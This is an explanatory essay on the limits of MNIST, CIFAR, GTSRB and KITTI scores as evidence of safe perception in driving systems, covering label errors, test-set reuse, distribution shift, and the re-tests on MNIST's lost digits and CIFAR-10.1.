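# What MNIST, CIFAR, GTSRB and KITTI can and cannot show about safe perception

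## What a benchmark score says and what a safety claim needs

MNIST, CIFAR, GTSRB and KITTI are public collections of labelled images and driving recordings that researchers use to score perception software. Perception is the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead". Each collection is a benchmark, meaning a fixed dataset with a task and a scoring rule, so teams can compare their systems on the same terms. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date the practice of benchmarking to the 1980s.

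| Dataset | Year | Content | Images (training / test) | Task | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | Handwritten digits, greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 60,000 / 10,000 | Name the digit (10 classes) | Accuracy or error rate |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 50,000 / 10,000 | Name the object (10 classes) | Accuracy or error rate |
| GTSRB | 2011 | German traffic signs, one to an image | 39,209 / 12,630 | Name the sign (43 classes) | Accuracy or error rate |
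| KITTI, object detection | 2012 | Street scenes recorded from a car around Karlsruhe | 7,481 / 7,518 | Find cars, pedestrians and cyclists and draw a box around each | Average precision |

CIFAR-10 has a sibling, CIFAR-100, with the same number of images spread over 100 classes. Where the name CIFAR stands alone, it covers both.

Developers train a program, now nearly always a neural network, by feeding it the labelled examples in the training set and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They keep the test set out of this process and use it only for scoring. Accuracy is the share of test images the program labels correctly, and the error rate is the remainder. A classifier with 99% accuracy on MNIST gets 100 of the 10,000 test digits wrong. Scoring is more complicated on KITTI because a detector must also find the object. A predicted box counts only if it overlaps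 the true box by enough, and average precision summarises how many objects the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches a crossing and a woman steps off the kerb. The camera produces a grid of pixel values, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may add a cloud of points. Detection software finds the region that contains an object, and classification labels it "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a speed and a direction. Planning software then calculates whether her path will cross the car's and chooses whether to drive on, slow down or stop. Finally, the car sends the command to the brakes.

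An object's label matters as much as its bounding box. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can detect an obstacle but can't distinguish between the two, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use.

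MNIST tests only the classification of handwritten digits, which are already cropped and centred and are not something a car has to brake for. CIFAR-10 tests the same step on real objects, including cars, trucks, dogs and deer, but it has no class for people, so a pedestrian has no correct label. GTSRB tests the classification of traffic signs that have already been found and cropped. KITTI is much closer to driving. Its recordings combine lidar with front-facing stereo cameras and position data, and *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls it the pioneer in combining them. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) notes that KITTI's tasks include both detection and tracking. But a detector's output cannot change how the car moved when the data was recorded in Karlsruhe, so the detection score cannot show late or needless braking.

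Three of the four datasets, then, test a task that some safety engineers leave out of their analysis. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), from the car supplier Bosch, explicitly excludes tasks with one label per image, because driving requires the location and class of many things at once. The separation between perception tasks is also weakening. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes a move from one narrow model per task to large general-purpose models that share a representation across tasks. A score for classifying cropped images therefore covers less of the process from camera input to braking than it did before.

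### From "99% on the test set" to "safe on the road"

A safety claim differs in form from a test score. It might be that on certain roads, in daylight and rain, at up to 50 km/h, the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in no more than a given number of encounters per million. The roads, light, weather and speeds in this claim describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The standard definition, which Abrecht and colleagues take from the engineering body SAE, covers environment, geography and time of day as well as the traffic and road features that must be present or absent.

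An engineer who bases a safety claim on a benchmark score has to assume that the labels are correct, that the test set is fresh, that its examples are independent, and that conditions in use will resemble the test data. The engineer must also assume that the score measures the errors that cause harm, and that the rest of the system can tolerate the errors that remain. If any of these assumptions fails, the 99% may still accurately describe the results on the test set, but it no longer supports the safety claim.

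**Correct labels.** A test compares answers with labels, so a wrong label makes a right answer count as an error and can make a wrong answer count as correct. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) states in half a sentence that all inputs in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets are correctly labelled, a large claim given that MNIST alone has 70,000 digits. Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, engineers at the supplier Valeo, warn in *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that label errors become significant just when researchers start to treat decimal points of improvement as essential. On a test set of 10,000 images, a lead of 0.1 percentage points is ten images, so ten wrong labels could account for it.

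**A fresh test set.** A team that tests, adjusts its model and tests again has begun to fit the model to the test set, even if it never trains on the test images. Withholding the test labels does not fully prevent this, because each returned score reveals a little about the test set. Publication makes the effect worse because papers report the best result but not how many times the model failed on the same data before it was adjusted to succeed. Uřičář and colleagues call this survivorship bias.

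**Independent examples.** Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the score partly measures memory. For this reason, each city in Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, appears in only one part of the data. Dependence within the test set is a separate problem, because thirty frames of one pedestrian are much weaker evidence than one frame each of thirty pedestrians. Uřičář and colleagues report that engineers in industry commonly reduce independence further by looking for hard cases in the test set and adding them, or similar new pictures, to the training set.

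A safety claim based on a benchmark score needs the conditions of use to resemble those of the test. Any difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the content is familiar but fog, darkness or a faulty sensor changes the image, from semantic shift, where an object of a known class has unfamiliar attributes or surroundings. Examples of semantic shift are people in winter coats, for a detector trained in summer, and a truck lying on its side. They treat novelty separately. If a dog runs into the road and the software has no class for dogs, none of its available answers is correct.

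Benchmark makers usually draw the training and test sets from the same source, so a high score does not settle any of this. The world also changes after the data is recorded. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets and which a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. Some situations cannot be recorded by ordinary means. An automatic parking system must brake for a toddler sitting behind the car, but Uřičář and colleagues point out that the law in most countries forbids staging that scene. Ferreira and colleagues caution that unfamiliar data is not always dangerous and that a system can still fail on familiar data, such as images of an ordinary street.

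A safety claim needs a score that weights errors by the harm they could cause. Accuracy weights all errors equally, but for a driving system, labeling a person as road is far worse than labeling a bus as a truck, and missing a nearby object is usually worse than missing a distant one. Uřičář and colleagues give an example from lane markings. One model traces a solid line too thinly but without a break, while another gets the width right but leaves gaps. The second model scores higher on overlap, yet its output looks like a dashed line, which has a different legal meaning. A benchmark can also be too strict. A car needs only a coarse detection of a pedestrian to start braking, so a perfect outline should earn no extra credit.

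A wrong output does not always lead to a dangerous action. If the software mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for another that also does, the car still stops. Quantifying this tolerance requires starting from the system's safety target and working out how well the model must perform. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign.

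In Pai's example the safety assessment allows the perception component to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies twelve images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if it detects it in at least six of them. Seven misses therefore lose the sign. If *p* is the chance of a miss on one image and the images are independent, the chance of losing the sign is

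$$P(\text{sign lost})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 10%, which gives about 5 in 100,000. A detector that fails on one image in ten is therefore good enough here, though it would look poor on any leaderboard.

The result depends on the misses being independent across images. If snow covers half the sign, it covers half the sign in all twelve images. In the extreme case, where the misses always come together, a 10% miss rate per image is a 10% miss rate per sign, or 500 times the target. Pai states this assumption, along with others, such as that nothing else in the scene looks like a no-entry sign. He also calculates that it would take 26,393 independent, representative samples to estimate the error rate to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger deviation.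 That is more than twice the size of the largest test set in the table above. So a per-image score well below 99% can be enough, and one above 99% can be too low, depending on how the errors cluster and what the rest of the system does with them.

### Ranking, fault-finding and reliability

How much these problems matter depends on how the benchmark is used. Ranking methods requires only that the better method on the test set is also better elsewhere. Bad labels and repeated testing distort every method's score, often in much the same way. Abrecht and colleagues cite work in which leakage from a reused test set made the performance figure unreliable but did not necessarily lead to the wrong choice of model. The yearly competition for neural network verification uses MNIST and CIFAR-10 to rank tools that try to prove properties of a network. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order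 Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses both datasets for that reason.

Fault-finding requires even less, because a single failure is enough. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) uses generative models to produce new test inputs for classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. If a generated digit is plainly a 4 and the classifier outputs 9, the fault is real even if the dataset is artificial. A search that finds no faults is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs someone thought to generate.

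Only an estimate of reliability in use needs all the assumptions to hold at the same time. The usual mistake is to rank methods on CIFAR-10 and then write the conclusion as if the experiment had measured how often a car will fail.

### Why safety research keeps using them

The mistake matters because much safety research uses these datasets. A systematic review of research on certifying machine learning for safety-critical systems identified 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, on subjects including robustness, verification, uncertainty and explainability. MNIST and CIFAR were the default datasets. The reviewers criticised the lack of diversity in datasets and model types, and called for closer ties between universities and industry.

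Newer counts cover neighbouring fields, so they can show whether the habit has lasted, but they don't update the review's own figures. *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024) surveyed 542 articles and found that MNIST and CIFAR were the most used datasets. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a survey of attacks that copy a model by querying it, counted 38 papers that used CIFAR-10, 21 that used MNIST, 13 that used GTSRB and 8 that used CIFAR-100. In the most recent count, which covers 56 papers on image augmentation (altering images to obtain more of them), *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) puts the much larger ImageNet first with 18.56%, ahead of CIFAR-100 with 11.34% and CIFAR-10 with 10.31%. Verification has changed less, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists MNIST,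 CIFAR-10 and GTSRB among the field's standard benchmarks. KITTI, the only one of the four datasets that shows whole street scenes, is not among the leaders in any of these counts.

Researchers give mostly practical reasons for choosing these datasets. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation* chose CIFAR-10 because other augmentation researchers use it and because its small size allows fast experiments on limited hardware. It preferred CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 because results are less stable with CIFAR-100's 100 test images per class than with CIFAR-10's 1,000. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* also cites wide use in earlier work. These are decent reasons for choosing a dataset to compare methods, but none of them concerns roads, cameras or the consequences of an error.

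## MNIST and the reuse of a small test set

MNIST, the oldest of the four datasets, came out of an attempt to read census forms by machine. In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check claims that computers could read handwriting, and in 1992 the two agencies held an open test. NIST sent the participants a training set of characters from 2,100 Census field workers. The test set came from 500 high school students, who had filled in similar forms in class.

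Participants noticed that the students' digits seemed harder to read. In a test described in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992), a simple classifier trained on Census workers' digits misread 1.7% of other Census workers' digits and 6.8% of the students' digits. When trained on students' digits instead, it misread 3.8% of other students' digits and 3.5% of Census workers' digits. The students crossed their sevens far more often, and Kodak cut its error rate from 4.7% to 4.1% just by adding crossed sevens to its training data. The organisers also suspected that the workers who returned the form were more motivated than students filling it in for a class. In addition, the software that cut out the workers' characters failed on many of them, perhaps the hardest, so these never reached the dataset.

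So changing the writers quadrupled the error rate, even on a task as narrow as reading single digits. NIST told potential buyers not to base a purchase on the results and to test any system on their own data in a realistic setting.

### From census forms to a benchmark

The difference between the two groups of writers complicated comparisons of learning methods. LeCun, Cortes and Burges argue in *The MNIST Database* that sensible conclusions require results that do not depend on which data are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed the sources, splitting the students into two groups of 250 and putting one group's digits in the training set and the other's in the test set. They then added digits from Census workers to bring each set to 60,000, with no writer appearing in both sets. They scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 × 28 pixel image.

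Mixing the two groups' digits made the comparison of methods fairer but removed the shift that had raised the error rate fourfold. An MNIST score measures performance on new digits from the same two groups of people who supplied the training digits. It does not measure how performance would change on digits from a third group.

The standard version of MNIST has 10,000 test digits. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) guess that this is because the full set of 60,000 was annoyingly slow to process on the computers of the time. MNIST's creators never distributed the other 50,000, which were later lost.

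Yadav and Bottou later traced each image to its writer. The first 5,001 test digits come from students and the other 4,999 from only 48 Census employees, about 104 digits each. (The makers' page says the easier Census digits come first, but Yadav and Bottou matched the individual images.) Digits written by the same person are not independent examples. Yadav and Bottou worry little about this, because the employees' digits are very clean and contribute few errors. But if a classifier makes 100 errors on MNIST, nearly all on the students' digits, its error rate for students is close to 2%, twice the published 1%.

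### The lost digits

Yadav and Bottou went back to NIST's original scans to recreate the missing digits. They worked from a two-paragraph description of the procedure in a 1994 paper and some resampling code that had survived in an old software library. Their first attempt produced images that looked like MNIST but did not match it digit for digit. They then found that the lightest zero in their training set was the same digit as the lightest zero in MNIST, and they corrected the centring and resampling by comparing such pairs pixel by pixel. They used an algorithm to pair every reconstructed image with its closest original, and found the remaining errors by looking at the worst matches. They tuned the procedure using only the training images.

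The reconstruction is not perfect, and about 0.25% of the training images are off by one pixel. To see whether this mattered, Yadav and Bottou trained LeNet-5, a 1998 convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image). It misread 0.82% of the official test digits and 0.81% of the reconstructed versions, so flaws in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain its higher error rate of 1.08% on the 50,000 lost digits.

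They tested other classifiers in the same way, including four entries from an online MNIST challenge, labelled TFKR below. All ten classifiers in the table were trained on the official training set.

| Classifier | Error on official test set (10,000 digits) | Error on lost digits (50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| VGG-11, convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
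| ResNet-18, convolutional network | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| TFKR-c, convolutional network | 0.46% | 0.56% |
| TFKR-d, convolutional network | 0.58% | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5, convolutional network | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| TFKR-b, convolutional network | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Fully connected network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Nearest neighbours (vote of the 3 most similar training images) | 2.95% | 3.19% |

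Every classifier does worse on the lost digits, perhaps partly by chance and partly because of twenty-five years of tuning on the same 10,000 images. All ten classifiers share the official test set, so if those digits happen to be slightly easy, all ten scores will be slightly too good. The nearest-neighbour method has almost nothing to tune except the number of neighbours, yet its error rate rises by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet-5's, which suggests that tuning is not the only cause. Yadav and Bottou conclude that "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared.

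The lost digits are also about as close to the official ones as new data can be. They come from the same collection, and the same students wrote the student digits in both sets. Even a small change in how the images are prepared can matter more than expected. A rounding error leaves the average official digit half a pixel off centre, and Yadav and Bottou found that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the official test set.

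### How precise an error rate is

A different set of 10,000 digits from the same writers would give a slightly different error rate by luck alone. A confidence interval expresses how large this effect is likely to be. If a classifier gets a share *ν* of *n* independent test images wrong, the usual 95% interval is

$$\nu \pm 2\sqrt{\frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{n}}.$$

For an error rate of 1% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 1% ± 0.2 points, or 80 to 120 errors. If researchers repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many images.

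The formula holds for a single use of the test set. A team that tries many classifiers is more likely to find one that scores well by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% risk of error by the number of experiments. Yadav and Bottou give the example of a classifier with 200 errors in 10,000, an error rate of 2%. After 50 experiments, the confidence interval around that rate widens to about ± 0.5 points. A second classifier with 170 errors, or 1.7%, falls well inside that interval, so on this evidence it may be no better than the first.

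But both classifiers read the same digits, and a paired comparison makes use of that. Suppose that 160 digits defeat both. These digits say nothing about which classifier is better. The first also misreads 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misreads 10 that the first gets right. If the two were equally good, these 50 digits should split roughly evenly, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely. With $n_{12}$ for the 40 and $n_{21}$ for the 10, the first classifier is worse with 95% confidence if

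$$n_{12}-n_{21}\ \ge\ 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}.$$

Here the left side is 30 and the right side about 12, so the conclusion would survive a Bonferroni correction for up to 4,545 comparisons, whereas 50 experiments were enough to make the error rate itself uncertain.

### Why rankings outlast error rates

The Bonferroni correction assumes that the researcher planned all the experiments in advance, but in practice researchers look at the last score before they design the next model. Hardt and Recht show the possible effect with a two-class example. A researcher creates many models that guess at random, keeps those that score above 50% on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. The combined model scores well above 50% on that test set but only about 50% on any other. With *k* models and *n* test images, the gap between the test score and the true accuracy can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$,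 compared with $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ when the models are fixed beforehand. For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, these are about 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

Hardt and Recht give two reasons why the damage is much smaller in practice. First, real models resemble each other and tend to fail on the same hard images, so researchers learn little new from each score. Second, researchers mostly care whether a model beats the previous record, so they use the other scores less than the worst case allows. Hardt and Recht don't think these two effects are the full explanation.

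The table above fits this account. Only two pairs of adjacent classifiers swap ranks on the lost digits: VGG-11 with ResNet-18, and LeNet-5 with TFKR-b. In both cases the official scores differed by 0.04 points, or four images. Pairs with a larger official gap kept their order. An earlier experiment with newly collected CIFAR-10 images also found worse scores in much the same order.

A developer choosing between two digit readers can therefore rely on the MNIST ranking for longer than on the error rates behind it. But a ranking can't show that a system meets the error limit in a safety claim. LeNet-5 would have met a limit of 1% on the official digits and missed it on the lost ones. Reuse is still a smaller problem than a change in who wrote the digits. LeNet-5's error rate rose by about a third through some mix of reuse and chance, while the error rate of NIST's classifier quadrupled when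 the writers changed from Census workers to students. Yadav and Bottou likewise consider a shifting data distribution far more dangerous than an overused test set.

### Nine errors in 10,000

The best published error rate on MNIST is 0.09%, or nine wrong digits. An, Lee and colleagues (2020) achieved it in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* by combining the votes of groups of simple networks. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) still lists it as the record.

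A count of nine errors has an interval of plus or minus six, even on a test set that nobody has used before. A simpler ensemble by An and colleagues made 13 errors. If the nine-error model corrected seven of these and added three new ones, the paired test would not distinguish the two, because the difference of four is below the required 5.4. An and colleagues also report both figures as "up to", so they are best cases, not averages. A few wrong labels could also reverse the order. According to Hardt and Recht, the digits that the best models still misread are a few pathological ones, so getting another four right is little evidence of how well a model reads ordinary handwriting.

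Comparisons with people are also uncertain. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* gives an estimated human error of 0.2%, which would make the record error rate lower than the human one. In the 1992 test, a person who read 10,000 of the students' digits at about two a second got 1.57% wrong. The two figures differ by a factor of about eight, presumably because the digits and the pace were different.

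### MNIST as a first filter

MNIST is still useful for checking that code works. LeNet-5 passed 99% accuracy in 1998, so a new convolutional network that stays at 90% very probably contains a bug. MNIST can also show that an unfamiliar method learns something from images and is worth testing on a harder dataset, and it can rank digit classifiers whose scores are far enough apart.

An error rate on MNIST can't give the error rate of even a closely related task. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) gives the example of reading five-digit US postal codes. If a classifier misreads a single digit with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, it gets at least one of five digits wrong with probability $1-(1-e)^5$. LeNet-5's 0.82% would become about 4%. When the researchers tested a support vector machine on 10,000 such codes, it did better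 than the formula predicted. The formula assumes that the codes and the MNIST test set have the same mix of digits, or that the classifier's error rate is the same for all ten digits. But the most common digits in the codes are 0, 3, 4 and 5, while in the test set they are 1, 2, 7 and 9. A different mix could just as well have made the result worse than predicted.

Researchers who defend MNIST usually point out that experiments on it need little computing time. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) concedes that the task "can be considered as solved" but still treats it as a useful minimum benchmark for comparing algorithms on a small scale. On one ordinary graphics card, a network can go through the whole training set more than 50 times in a few minutes. A team with twenty ideas can try them all in an afternoon and reserve more computationally demanding experiments for the few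 that work.

The objection is that methods which work on MNIST often do much worse on harder images. One example is tensor networks, which come from quantum physics and replace one enormous table of numbers with many small linked ones. According to *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024), one type, the hierarchical tree, reached almost 95% accuracy on MNIST but 75% on CIFAR-10. A low-rank tree reached 98.3% on MNIST, and a variant of it reached 90.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits. The error rate was about five times higher on the harder images in the first case and nearly six times higher in the second.

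These figures are limited evidence. CIFAR-10 is harder for every method, so a lower score there does not by itself show that this one is poor. And 95% on MNIST was already poor, given what LeNet-5 had achieved in 1998, so a strict filter would have rejected the hierarchical tree at the first step. Still, nobody could have predicted the 75% from the 95%. A bad MNIST result is thus a reasonable ground for dropping a method that is supposed to read images, but a good one only justifies further testing.

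Screening ideas on MNIST can also reject good ones. If ordinary networks already get 99.5% of the digits right, a technique that would halve the errors on street scenes can gain at most half a point on MNIST, and a researcher may conclude that it does nothing. This is a fault of MNIST, not of low-compute datasets in general. *Exploring the Performance of ML/DL Architectures on the MNIST-1D Dataset* (2026) argues for a one-dimensional relative of MNIST that takes little compute and still shows the strengths and limits of different designs. A trained human expert scores 96% on it, so the better methods still have room to score higher than the others.

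## CIFAR-10 and what happens on newly collected images

Yadav and Bottou could test MNIST classifiers on new digits because NIST's original scans had survived. CIFAR-10 has no similar store of unused images, so researchers had to build a second test set by repeating the steps that produced the first. This let them measure how classifiers perform on images that nobody had used to tune them. Every classifier they tested scored lower on the new set than on the original.

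### How CIFAR was made

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million colour pictures released in 2007. A program fed about 75,000 nouns to several internet search engines, saved roughly 1,000 to 2,500 pictures for each noun and shrank each one to 32 × 32 pixels. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Many of the pictures had little or nothing to do with the noun used to find them.

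Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton wanted a cleanly labeled subset of this collection. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), they chose ten classes, gathered the WordNet nouns that belong to each (such as "Chihuahua" under "dog") and paid students to sort through the pictures. They then checked the students' choices and removed near-copies.

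The students were told to accept a picture only if they would probably use the class name when asked what the main object was. Wrongly accepting a picture was considered worse than wrongly rejecting one. They had to reject line drawings and any picture with two equally prominent objects, but they kept unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds. So CIFAR-10 is varied, but each image shows one object that a person could name. A camera on a car also captures pictures that the students would have rejected, such as those with two equally prominent objects.

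The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* defines "automobile" to include saloons and SUVs, and "truck" to include only big trucks. Neither class includes pickup trucks. CIFAR-100 has narrower classes, sorted into 20 groups. Unlike CIFAR-10, it has classes for people (baby, boy, girl, man and woman), bicycles, buses and pickup trucks.

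The mix of images within a CIFAR-10 class can be odd. The most common noun behind the airplanes is "stealth bomber", which accounts for about one in eleven, and the most common behind the birds is "cassowary". Accuracy on "airplane" is an average over that mix.

In 2020 Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels in Tiny Images, according to Lero, the Irish software research centre where she worked. MIT took the collection down. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), MIT blamed the automatic use of WordNet nouns and said that the pictures were too many and too small to check by eye. In a passage quoted in Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*, MIT added that it would not put the collection back online and asked researchers to stop using it. CIFAR-10 stayed in circulation, and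 its entry in the UCI Machine Learning Repository mentions the retraction. New test images for CIFAR-10 now have to come from somewhere else, which adds one more difference between old and new data.

### Two thousand new images

Before Tiny Images was withdrawn, Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and listed the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. One researcher then did the students' job, following the original instructions. For each noun, the researcher looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images and picked similar ones from the rest of Tiny Images. This produced about 9,000 candidates in total. A second researcher reviewed them and removed any that seemed unclear.

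They drew 2,000 images at random from the remainder to form the new set, CIFAR-10.1, keeping each noun's share the same as in CIFAR-10. They also removed near-copies of other images in the new set or in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier until the set was finished, so they could not have favoured images that classifiers often get wrong.

They then tested 34 classifiers, all trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 15.4 percentage points. The table shows eight of the 34, with error rates calculated from the accuracies.

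| Classifier | Accuracy, old → new | Drop (points) | Error, old → new | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% → 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.6% → 4.5% | 2.8 |
| Shake-Shake 112 with AutoAugment | 98.1% → 93.9% | 4.3 | 1.9% → 6.1% | 3.2 |
| Shake-Shake 64 with Cutout | 97.1% → 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.9% → 7.0% | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% → 89.7% | 6.2 | 4.1% → 10.3% | 2.5 |
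| ResNet-110 | 93.5% → 85.2% | 8.3 | 6.5% → 14.8% | 2.3 |
| VGG-15 | 93.0% → 84.9% | 8.1 | 7.0% → 15.1% | 2.2 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% → 77.5% | 11.0 | 11.5% → 22.5% | 2.0 |
| Random features, 256,000 filters | 85.6% → 73.1% | 12.5 | 14.4% → 26.9% | 1.9 |

(The drops come from unrounded accuracies.)

The best classifier is also the most robust in points of accuracy, losing only 2.9, but it makes nearly three times as many errors on the new images as on the old ones. The random-features model loses 12.5 points, but its errors do not quite double. The runner-up's errors grow by the largest factor. The error columns matter more for a safety claim, which usually sets a limit on errors. If the limit were 2%, the two best classifiers would meet it on the old images and miss it by a wide margin on the new ones.

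The ranking hardly changed. The first four classifiers kept their places, and none of the 34 moved by more than four. A straight line describes the relation well, with accuracies in percent:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7.$$

Each point gained on the old test set therefore goes with about 1.7 points on the new one. Replacing each accuracy by 100 minus the error rate gives

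$$\text{err}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{err}_{\text{old}} + 3.7.$$

The constant 3.7 explains the last column of the table, because it is small next to an old error rate of 14% but about twice an old error rate of 1.9%. The best classifier already does better than the line predicts (4.5% errors, against 6.4%), so we shouldn't conclude from the line that a classifier with a perfect old score would still make 3.7% errors on the new images.

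The old test set can also understate an improvement. In an earlier version of the work, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) looked at Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each training image. Adding it to one network raised accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on the old images, or 12 images in 10,000, and by about 1.5 points on the new ones. A team that judged Cutout by that network's accuracy on the old images might well have dropped it.

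### Why accuracy fell

Let $L$ be a classifier's error rate, $S$ the old test set and $S'$ the new one. Let $D$ and $D'$ be the much larger, imaginary supplies of images from which the two sets are random samples. Recht and colleagues split the rise in the error rate into three parts:

$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_D-L_S)+(L_{D'}-L_D)+(L_{S'}-L_{D'}).$$

The adaptivity gap, $L_D-L_S$, comes from years of tuning on the same test images. The distribution gap, $L_{D'}-L_D$, arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones. The sampling gap, $L_{S'}-L_{D'}$, comes from the chance selection of these particular 2,000 images. Because nobody can observe $D$ or $D'$, Recht and colleagues argue about which gaps could be large enough to explain the drop in accuracy, rather than putting a number on each.

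A typical VGG or ResNet network lost eight points of accuracy on the new images. Sampling error is too small to explain this drop, because the 95% confidence interval with 2,000 images is about ±1.2 points.

If later classifiers scored higher because more years of tuning had fitted them to the test images, their lead over earlier classifiers should shrink on new images. It grew instead. Recht and colleagues concede that this does not rule out a tuning effect that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by about the same amount. Settling that would require images held back from the original collection. MNIST has such images in its lost digits, and no classifier's error rate rose by as much as half on those.

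That leaves the distribution gap as the leading explanation, but mostly by elimination, because direct tests found little evidence of a difference between the two sets. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding half of the new images to a VGG network's training data raised its accuracy on the other half only from 84.9% to 85.1% in one trial and 85.4% in another. Retuning the same network's settings raised its accuracy by about half a point.

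They also asked nine graduate students to label the images that were hardest for classifiers, 500 old and 115 new, without saying which were which. On average, the students did 0.8 points better on the new images. The test was small, as Recht and colleagues say, but it gives no sign that the new images are harder for people.

The strongest evidence for the explanation comes from another dataset. ImageNet's usual version has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, and its makers had crowd workers confirm that each picture shows its class. Recht and colleagues repeated this too, and recorded the share of workers who selected each picture. They then built three new test sets from the same pool of candidates, all correctly labelled:

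| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same range of shares as the original set | 73% | −11.8 |
| Share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Highest share in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets of pictures had the same source, classes and labelling procedure, but a difference in how readily people recognised the pictures changed accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the convolutional networks tested. The choice of pictures probably had a similar effect with CIFAR-10, where a researcher selected the new ones by eye.

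CIFAR-10.1 matches CIFAR-10 in source, nouns, resolution and labelling rules, and a network trained to tell the two apart could barely do so. Error rates were still two to three times as high on CIFAR-10.1. Finding no obvious difference between a validation set and recordings from the road therefore does not show that the error rate will be the same on the road.

### Near-copies in the test set

Some of CIFAR-10's test images are duplicates or near-duplicates of training images. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) trained a small network to represent each image as a list of numbers, then used these to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the most similar, and stopped after twenty in a row that were not duplicates. Exact copies, different edits of the same photograph, and pairs so alike that the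 difference shows only at a second glance all counted as duplicates.

The reported share of test images with duplicates is 3.3% in CIFAR-10 and 10% in CIFAR-100, including duplicates within the test set. The training data contains duplicates of 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. Networks misclassify very few of these images. ResNet-110 had an error rate of 0% on the CIFAR-10 duplicates, compared with 5.3% on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and 2.9% on the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 26.1% on the whole CIFAR-100 test set.

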